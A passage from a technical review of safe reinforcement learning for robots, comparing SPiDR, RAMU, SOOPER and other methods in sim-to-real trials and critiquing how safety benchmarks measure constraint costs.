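On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomization and had a lower cost. The cars trained with domain randomization often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower cars did not.

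Overshooting loses a lot of reward because the car receives 1 per step only while it is within 0.3 m of the goal. A car that slides past and takes 60 steps to return loses up to 60, far more than it gains by arriving a few steps sooner. It also temporarily loses the reward it received for getting closer.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car needs at least 0.25 m to stop from 2 m/s and about 1 m from 4 m/s. If it starts braking at the edge of the 0.6 m wide area around the goal, it can stop inside from 2 m/s, but from 4 m/s it stops about 0.4 m past the far side. A good policy brakes earlier, but the training model doesn't include the limit that tyre grip puts on braking, so a policy trained on it may brake too late.

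This advantage depends on the task. The car has to stop at its goal, so driving too fast is a disadvantage there as well as a danger near obstacles. If the task had rewarded only distance covered, the same caution would probably have lowered the score.

### RAMU on the Go1, and what the simulated tests predicted

RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest. If that percentage covers all 50 runs, RAMU succeeded in six. SPiDR completed every trial without falling.

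This doesn't show that SPiDR's penalty works better than RAMU's risk measure. RAMU trained with its default settings on a single nominal simulator, and As and colleagues believe this is the main reason it fell. The domain randomization result supports this explanation, since those policies walked well without a penalty for uncertainty. RAMU might do much better with randomized simulators, a combination they left for future work.

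Domain randomization exceeded its budget both in simulation and on the real robot, while SPiDR stayed within its budget in both. RAMU's results were less consistent. It performed about as well as SPiDR on the RWRL tasks, which include a running quadruped, but could barely walk on the Go1. RaceCar was a better indicator, because RAMU exceeded its limit there. The RWRL quadruped is a different robot with a different task, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that coping with a few changed parameters in simulation is weak evidence that a policy will work on a real robot.

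### Lowering the budget in simulation

As and colleagues compared SPiDR with *constraint tightening*, a simpler method that trains with a stricter cost limit. They trained policies in simulation with limits of 7.5 and 0, then tested them on the real car. The stricter limits reduced the car's cost, but not enough to meet the original limit.

With a budget of 0, training did not reach a policy that satisfied the constraint, partly because of how the training algorithm adjusts its penalty. The penalty falls only when the cost is below the budget. The cost cannot be below 0, so any cost early in training raises the penalty permanently.

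As and colleagues also object that tightening the cost budget is indiscriminate. Adding a constant $b$ to the cost of every step raises every policy's discounted cost by $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, cutting the budget by 5 is therefore equivalent to adding 0.05 to the cost of every step, whether the car is rolling slowly along a straight or accelerating through a bend. Tightening the budget enough to make the bend safe could make the car needlessly cautious elsewhere.

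They don't discuss a further problem with tightening the budget. A sharp turn that is dangerous only because real tyres slip has no cost in simulation, so it satisfies any budget, including 0. Tightening therefore gives the agent no direct reason to avoid the turn, whereas SPiDR can at least penalise the acceleration that leads up to it.

The comparison was uneven, though, because As and colleagues report car results for four nonzero values of $\lambda$ (45, 55, 60 and 65) but only two tightened budgets. A budget between 0 and 7.5 might have avoided the training problem and still lowered the cost enough.

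### Choosing the penalty on the real robot

As and colleagues define zero-shot safety as meeting the constraint without direct interaction with the real system. They trained each policy only in simulation, so the transfer was zero-shot in that sense, but they also used the robots to decide which policy to keep.

Simulation gives only a rough range for $\lambda$, in which the penalty is about as large as the cost of a violation. The policy with the largest $\lambda$ runs on the robot first, followed by policies with smaller values until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the car, $\lambda=45$ met the limit and performed well.

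A method that needs trials on the robot to set its main parameter arguably isn't zero-shot. As and colleagues reply that the first deployment is already safe if the parameter's starting value is large enough, and that later trials are meant only to improve performance. They suggest choosing the starting value from prior knowledge, such as how accurate the simulator is.

This reply is sound, but nobody knows in advance what counts as large enough. The first deployment may be safe without any robot data, but the policy that is both safe and performs well uses a $\lambda$ chosen with robot data.

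Stopping the search when the cost is close to the budget leaves little of the safety margin that the penalty had created, so a little wear on the robot could push the cost over budget. A handful of trials also gives a noisy estimate of the cost. If the cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 1.8, so a policy whose true expected cost is 1 above the budget would appear safe nearly three times in ten.

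Tangri and Calliess provide independent evidence on the starting value. They followed the same procedure with SPiDR on three transfer tasks, using altered simulators in place of the real system. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a robot runs under a speed limit. PointGoal is a Safety Gym-style navigation task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles to avoid.

| Task | $\lambda$ from the starting rule | Values tried | Value chosen |
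|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 7 | 7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.03, 0 | 0.1 |
| PointGoal | 0.66 | 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0 | 0.1 |
| IcyLake | 120 | 10, 5, 3, 1 | 5 |

The starting rule gave values about 7 to 70 times as large as those they eventually chose. On IcyLake, no policy could meet the penalised budget at the starting value. In that situation CRPO, the algorithm they used, only lowers the penalised cost and never improves the reward. The first deployment could then easily be safe, but only because the agent has learned almost nothing about its task.

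A very large $\lambda$ has another drawback when no policy can meet the penalised budget. The penalty can outweigh the actual cost, so the agent mainly learns to avoid states where the simulators disagree, even if other states have more violations. The advice to start with the largest value therefore makes sense only while some policy can still meet that budget.

With the chosen values, SPiDR stayed safe on all three tasks but earned less reward than Tangri and Calliess's own method, Dejavu. They point out that SPiDR, unlike Dejavu, needed tuning for each test environment. However, Dejavu needs data from an existing safe policy, and they haven't tested it on hardware.

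### SOOPER: learning after deployment

A learning algorithm can use data from the robot directly to improve the policy. SOOPER, which Manuel Wendl, Yarden As and colleagues presented in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, takes this approach. Its cautious backup policy, called the *prior*, can come from a simulator or recorded data. The prior takes over from the exploring policy when a pessimistic estimate of the run's total cost reaches the budget.

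To make that estimate, SOOPER trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict how the real system moves, and adds a cost where their predictions disagree. SPiDR adds a similar penalty, but its simulators never receive data from the robot, so the penalty stays the same however often the robot runs. SOOPER's networks improve with each run, and as their uncertainty shrinks, the exploring policy can go further before the prior has to take over.

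The exploring policy trains inside this learned model, where its mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends when the prior would have taken over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior would have earned from that point. If this estimate is 20, a shortcut that earns 5 before triggering the takeover is worth 25, so the agent will prefer a route that earns 30 without a takeover, but not one that earns 22. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, since data from those states allow it to try more policies safely.

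*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* gives a safety guarantee and a bound on the total reward lost to learning, compared with always using the best safe policy. Under the paper's assumptions, this loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. One assumption is that the cost changes smoothly with the state and action, at a known maximum rate. RaceCar's cost jumps at the edge of an obstacle, so neither the guarantee nor the bound strictly applies to the car on which the researchers tested SOOPER.

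The simulated tests came first and covered five tasks from RWRL, Safety Gym and RaceCar. All the methods started from the same prior, which was trained under one set of dynamics before learning continued under another. The tests compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with CRPO and an adjustable penalty, neither of which guarantees safety during learning.

The researchers recorded the highest cost during learning, which is a stricter measure than the cost of the final policy. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so. However, each cost estimate typically averaged 128 runs, so individual runs could still have exceeded the budget.

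SOOPER met its constraint in two further simulated tests. In one, the agent controlled the cart-pole from camera images under changed dynamics. In the other, the prior for a Safety Gym navigation task came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

In the hardware trial, a remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER started with a prior trained in a simulator and then learned on the car. The controller ran at 60 steps per second, with delays in the motors and the motion-capture system. At 3 m/s the car travels 5 cm per step, so with a four-step delay it would move 20 cm closer to a tyre before responding.

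Across five seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and the final policy earned roughly twice as much reward as the prior. This suggests that a cautious policy from a simulator can earn much less reward than the cost limit allows. The gain might be smaller when starting from a SPiDR policy whose $\lambda$ had already been tuned on the car.

The result is encouraging, but it isn't an independent replication of the SPiDR trials. Yarden As is a lead author of both papers, and both sets of trials used a small remote-controlled car with the same kind of task.

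### Trials on arms, drones and a mobile robot

Other groups tested safety on hardware in 2026, often by counting collisions or hazards instead of comparing a cost with a budget. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a mobile robot indoors with and without a *shield*, a component that overrides unsafe actions. Before deployment, a verification procedure had certified 77.1% of the shield's possible inputs as safe. Over 18 episodes, the collision rate was 27.8% without the shield and zero with it, while the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time in both cases.

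These percentages correspond to 11 successes and 5 collisions in 18 episodes. If the shield had no effect, there would be about a 2% chance of all five collisions happening without it, so the difference is probably real. But zero collisions in 18 shielded episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The guarantee also requires properly calibrated safety sensors.

*SafeLoop* (2026) describes a system for robot arms that returns to an earlier safe position when it predicts a hazard. The researchers trained the decision component, which chooses when to go back, in simulation and used it unchanged on the real arms, but they retrained the risk predictor on labelled real images. Hazards fell by about 78% on average over three tasks, with 25 runs per task, and the success rate held steady. These trials mostly test whether the system handles real images, because the decision component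 receives a short summary of the risk instead of the images.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends constrained training from limiting expected cost to limiting the probability of a collision during an episode. It applies the method to humanoid and flying robots without further training on the hardware.

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of simulated and real constraint costs. The researchers trained a policy to fly a drone around obstacles, then tested it in Gazebo, a separate simulator with more detailed dynamics, and on a physical drone.

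| | Training simulator | Gazebo | Physical drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Constraint cost | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Average deepest intrusion into an obstacle | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | None |

The training simulator underestimated the physical drone's constraint cost by 0.167, or about 20% of the true value. The sim-to-sim test in Gazebo overestimated it by 3%, probably coming closer because Gazebo was more realistic than the training simulator and ran PX4, the same flight-control software as the real drone. A test that only altered a few parameters in the training simulator might have predicted the real cost less accurately.

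The worst intrusion in Gazebo was 97.1 mm, and the researchers suggest enlarging the obstacles during training to allow for intrusions of this size. Larger obstacles would penalise close passes that have no cost in the training simulator, which a smaller cost budget would not do. The physical drone made ten flights without an intrusion, which is limited evidence of safety because the true rate could still be as high as about one flight in four.

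*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) proposes a way to judge whether a policy is ready before any real trial. Its method trains a policy in stages and uses repeated simulation to estimate the *safe operating region*, the set of conditions in which the policy stays safe. The researchers then ran policies on a physical cart-pole and a drone, with and without disturbances. They compared policies from the first and last stages of training and found that a larger region was essential for successful deployment. Unlike the true cost, the size of the region can be estimated before deployment, but the estimate depends on the simulator.

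## How the suites represent safety, and what they leave out

Trials on robots are scarce and small, so most evidence about safe transfer comes from scores on RWRL, Safety Gym and RaceCar. The score is usually an average cost, calculated by a simple rule, under physics changes that researchers chose. Each of these choices can make a policy look safer than it is, although there are good reasons for most of them.

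### Averages and rare disasters

Suppose a policy has no cost in 95 of 100 episodes and a cost of 200 in the other 5. Its average cost is 10, well inside a budget of 25. A second policy has a cost of 20 in every episode. Measured by expected cost, the second policy is worse, although none of its episodes exceeds the budget.

Other limits, such as one on the probability of exceeding the budget, distinguish these policies. Gu and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which safe agents "never reach unsafe states". Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest checking for rare catastrophes with conditional value at risk, which here could be the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes.

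| Limit | 95 episodes at 0, 5 at 200 | Every episode at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | Met (10) | Met (20) |
| Cost at most 25 in at least 95% of episodes | Met (95%) | Met (100%) |
| Cost at most 25 in at least 99% of episodes | Broken (95%) | Met (100%) |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 25 | Broken (200) | Met (20) |
| No cost in any episode | Broken | Broken |

The probability limit depends on how many episodes exceed the budget, not on how far they exceed it. If the five bad episodes each had a cost of 20,000, the first policy would still pass the 95% limit, but its average cost of 1,000 would fail a limit on the average. Conditional value at risk catches both problems but is harder to estimate, because the worst 5% of 100 episodes is only five episodes.

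A dynamics shift can make rare disasters more common without pushing the average over the budget. For example, a shift that doubles the disasters from 5 to 10 raises the average to 20, which is still within the budget, so the transfer counts as safe under the benchmark.

Expected cost does have advantages. Costs add up step by step, so ordinary RL algorithms can learn to predict them. A budget also limits how often high-cost episodes can occur. If costs can't be negative and the average per episode is at most 25, at most 12.5% of episodes can cost 200 or more. That rate may be acceptable when the cost measures joint wear, but not when it measures collisions with people.

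Gu and colleagues warn that forbidding any violation, by setting the budget to zero, may ruin the reward. If random disturbances can cause any policy to commit a violation, no policy satisfies the rule. Testing can't confirm that a policy satisfies it either, since 100 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. Gu and colleagues also list a definition of safety as controlling recognised dangers to reach an acceptable level of risk, which is closer to what a budget does.

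Training on an expected-cost budget is therefore defensible. Reporting only the average cost is harder to justify, because the same test runs also give the share of episodes over budget and the worst cost without extra computation.

### When a touch costs as much as a crash

RWRL's constraints are yes-or-no conditions, so a foot that lands slightly too hard counts the same as one that lands ten times too hard. PointGoal2 counts each type of harm at most once per step, so hitting three vases at once is treated the same as hitting one.

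Counting safety violations per step can even favour speed. A hazard in PointGoal2 is 0.4 units across. A robot that crosses it at 0.02 units per step records 20 violations, while one moving twice as fast records 10. This makes sense if the hazard represents something like heat, where harm depends on time spent inside, but much less sense if it represents a fragile object.

RaceCar's energy-based cost handles impacts better, although a car that comes to rest inside an obstacle pays nothing more.

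Ji and colleagues describe the cost in Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks as the size of the robot's velocity. The sum of this cost over an episode measures distance travelled, so one step at a speed of 10 adds as much to the total as ten steps at a speed of 1. A budget on the total would limit the distance the robot travels more than its top speed.

Yes-or-no costs are easy to state and to check on a real machine, whereas with a graded cost someone has to decide how many scratches are as bad as a broken arm. A CMDP can also represent severity without a graded cost by using several constraints with separate budgets. For example, a designer could allow an average of 25 steps of light contact per episode but only 0.1 steps above a higher force limit. RWRL's force limits would allow this, but the transfer tests by As and colleagues don't use those limits.

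None of the three suites includes people, although Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that real constraints can also protect users and operators. Safety Gym's moving gremlins come closest to pedestrians, but the PointGoal2 transfer test has only vases and hazard zones, which do not step back or into the robot's path as a person might.

The suites also give the agent a complete cost function. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, operators of real systems often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. A policy can satisfy every specified constraint and still do something the operators assumed it would not.

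The suites may count some violations that would do no harm in practice, because engineers often put a watchdog around a learned controller to override dangerous actions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues still want the policy itself to account for the constraints, because otherwise it may learn to rely on the watchdog.

### Test ranges without a real machine behind them

The parameter ranges in the transfer tests don't appear to come from measurements of real machines. Dulac-Arnold et al. picked parameters for their effect on the policy, and As et al. list their ranges for PointGoal2 and RWRL without linking them to any physical robot.

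Some of the ranges are hard to explain physically. In the RWRL tests, friction falls by up to 0.95 for the quadruped but by at most 0.05 for the humanoid, although both could walk on the same wet floor. The humanoid's range is probably smaller because it falls over easily, so a bigger change would have left little to measure. In PointGoal2, mass rises by at most 5%, so a 10 kg robot that picks up a 1 kg load is outside the tested range.

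In PointGoal2, As and colleagues draw each parameter uniformly from its range, and averaging over the draws gives little weight to bad combinations. By the earlier estimate, the worst robot in the range coasts 1.75 times as far as the training robot, but with independent draws the average robot coasts only about 1.3 times as far. Only 1% of draws combine forward damping in its lowest tenth with mass in its highest tenth, so the average cost is a poor measure of safety for the robots that are hardest to stop.

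Arbitrary ranges are less of a problem when comparing two training methods, because both methods face the same test. A range measured on one robot would also be right only for that robot. Arbitrary ranges are more of a problem for someone who wants to know whether a passing policy is safe on their own robot. A curve of cost against the size of the change would help more than a single pass-or-fail result, because someone who has measured the friction in their robot's joints could look up the expected cost. Mankowitz and colleagues ran this kind of test in their first RWRL experiments.

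The transfer tests also leave out much of what goes wrong on real machines. Neither they nor RWRL's combined challenge measures how often a robot breaks its safety limits when its sensors stick or its joints gradually wear.

A simulator would be a good place to test how sensor faults affect safety, because it can calculate cost from the true state even when the policy receives a faulty reading. On a real robot, a stuck joint sensor may mislead the policy and also hide the resulting violation from the people measuring it.

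One reason to keep the difficulties separate is that the algorithms performed almost equally in the harder settings of the combined challenge. Adding one mild difficulty, such as a three-step delay, to a constrained task would mostly avoid this problem.

### What five seeds can establish

As and colleagues report the mean over each method's five training seeds with its standard error, which is the standard deviation across seeds divided by $\sqrt5$. Suppose the five policies have costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 28, and the budget is 25. The mean is 19 and the standard error is 2.8, so a graph would show an error bar from 16.2 to 21.8, entirely below the budget. But a team would deploy a single policy, and one of these five exceeds the budget.

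The error bar also indicates less certainty than many readers would assume. With five seeds and roughly normally distributed costs, a range of one standard error either side of the mean contains the true mean only about 63% of the time. A 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side and would run from 11.2 to 26.8, which includes the budget.

Even if all five policies are safe, the share of training runs that produce a safe policy could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Rare disasters are also easy to miss. A policy that averages one disaster every 20 episodes would complete 25 trials without any about 28% of the time.

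Five seeds give good evidence that SPiDR's penalty lowers cost in these tests, but much weaker evidence about how often a policy trained with it is safe. If two methods were equally good, the chance that all five policies from the first would have lower cost than all five from the second is 1 in 252. SPiDR was also safer than domain randomization on all six simulated tasks, so luck is a poor explanation.

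More seeds would help with the second question and would not take much computing. If 59 training runs all produced safe policies, one could be 95% confident that at least 95% of runs do. Each run by As and colleagues took under an hour, so 59 runs at that speed would take less than 59 hours of computing per task and method.

### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

An unrealistic benchmark can still be useful for choosing between policies if the policies that do better in it also do better in reality. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian and colleagues proposed measuring this with the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between several policies' scores in the simulator and their scores on the robot. A value near 1 means that simulated scores are a good guide to real ones, and a value near 0 means that they are no guide.

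Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, apply the same idea to rankings. They use Spearman's coefficient, which for $n$ policies without ties is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank in reality. If the simulator ranks five policies A, B, C, D, E and the robot ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four policies are off by one place. The sum is 4 and the coefficient is 0.8. A reversed ranking would give −1.

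Khor and Weng took snapshots of a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, late in two training runs. They ranked 13 snapshots by how well the robot stepped in place and 5 by how well it crossed soft, uneven ground littered with baseballs and frisbees. For the second test, the simulator pushed on the robot's ankles and feet instead of reproducing the ground.

| Real test | Score used for the prediction | Correlation with the real ranking |
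|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place | Reward during training | Negative |
| Stepping in place | Reward in a simulated copy of the test | Below 0.25 |
| Stepping in place | Reward in simulation against a trained attacker | Below 0.25 |
| Uneven ground, full reward | Reward in simulation with pushes | 1.0 |
| Uneven ground, stability only | Reward in simulation with pushes | −0.3 |

The last two rows use the same policies, robot and ground, and differ only in the score. When the score changed from a mixture of stability, efficiency and posture to stability alone, the correlation fell from perfect to slightly negative. Stability alone is closer to a safety cost than the mixture is, so a simulator that predicts reward well may still predict safety badly.

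With five policies, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.3 or lower about a third of the time, so the result is best read as no sign of predictive value. The snapshots also came from late in training, when reward had mostly levelled off, and policies of similar quality are hard to rank. A simulator might separate good policies from bad ones far more reliably than it ranks similar ones.

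Khor and Weng propose a more pessimistic score. They record how often each policy visits different states in simulation, then reweight those states to minimize the average reward while keeping the new weights within a limit $k$ of the originals. Ranking policies by this worst-case average raised the correlation to as much as 0.55 for stepping in place and 0.9 for stability on uneven ground. The method resembles RAMU but applies after training.

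They also offer a proof that the worst-case score ranks policies at least as reliably as the simulated average for any $k$, but it appears to be wrong because it relies on the reweighting never increasing the variance of the reward. For example, if a robot earns 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest, the variance is 0.09. With $k=0.11$, the worst permitted weights are about 80% and 20%, which raises the variance to about 0.16. The experimental gains don't depend on the proof, but the values of $k$ that gave the best results could be identified only by comparison with the real ranking.

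Correlation also doesn't measure whether a simulator underestimates costs. Suppose five policies have simulated costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and true costs of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The correlation is perfect, yet with a budget of 5 every policy passes in simulation and fails in reality. A useful test of how well a simulator predicts safety would also have to report underestimation of constraint costs.

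There is little evidence of this kind so far. The 2026 quadrotor study compared simulated and real constraint costs for only one policy, and measuring a correlation requires several policies. The car trials by As and colleagues covered five values of $\lambda$, which would be enough to begin such a comparison.

### Safe-Control-Gym and Gym4ReaL

Two other suites fill some of these gaps. Safe-Control-Gym, a set of robot control tasks, lets users both set constraints on a robot and disturb it. According to Ji and colleagues, the disturbances can affect the robot's inputs, state and inertial properties, such as mass. A single configuration can therefore combine a safety limit, an unexpected push and a heavier body, which RWRL's original experiments kept separate. The user still chooses the size of the disturbances, so the suite makes combined tests easier to run but no more realistic.

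*Gym4ReaL* instead takes its six tasks from applications: operating a dam, dispatching an elevator, managing a battery in a small power grid, picking up parts with a robot arm, trading currencies and supplying a town with water. The battery task uses real-world datasets and a detailed model of a battery that degrades with use, so the dynamics drift for a physical reason rather than on a designer's schedule. An episode can end because the battery has worn out.

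The robot-arm task is closer to the older suites because its simulation runs in MuJoCo, like the RWRL tasks that *Gym4ReaL* criticises for relying on virtual environments. But the task imitates a commercial work cell, and the agent chooses where to grasp instead of controlling each joint, since manufacturers rarely let customers change the low-level controller.

*Gym4ReaL* is a weaker test of safety limits than the CMDP suites. Its list of approaches suited to each task omits constrained RL and includes risk-averse learning only for the currency task. The dam task's reward is a sum of terms for meeting demand, preventing overflow and avoiding shortages. Over 13 simulated years, the trained agent avoided overflows much better than simple rules did, but an agent may still accept a flood if it earns enough reward from the other terms.

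The dam task could easily become a constrained transfer test. Overflow would become a separate constraint with its own limit, and the agent would train on ordinary years and be tested on unusually wet ones. Rainfall or river records would then determine the size of the shift, which is not possible in any of the RWRL, Safety Gym or RaceCar tests.
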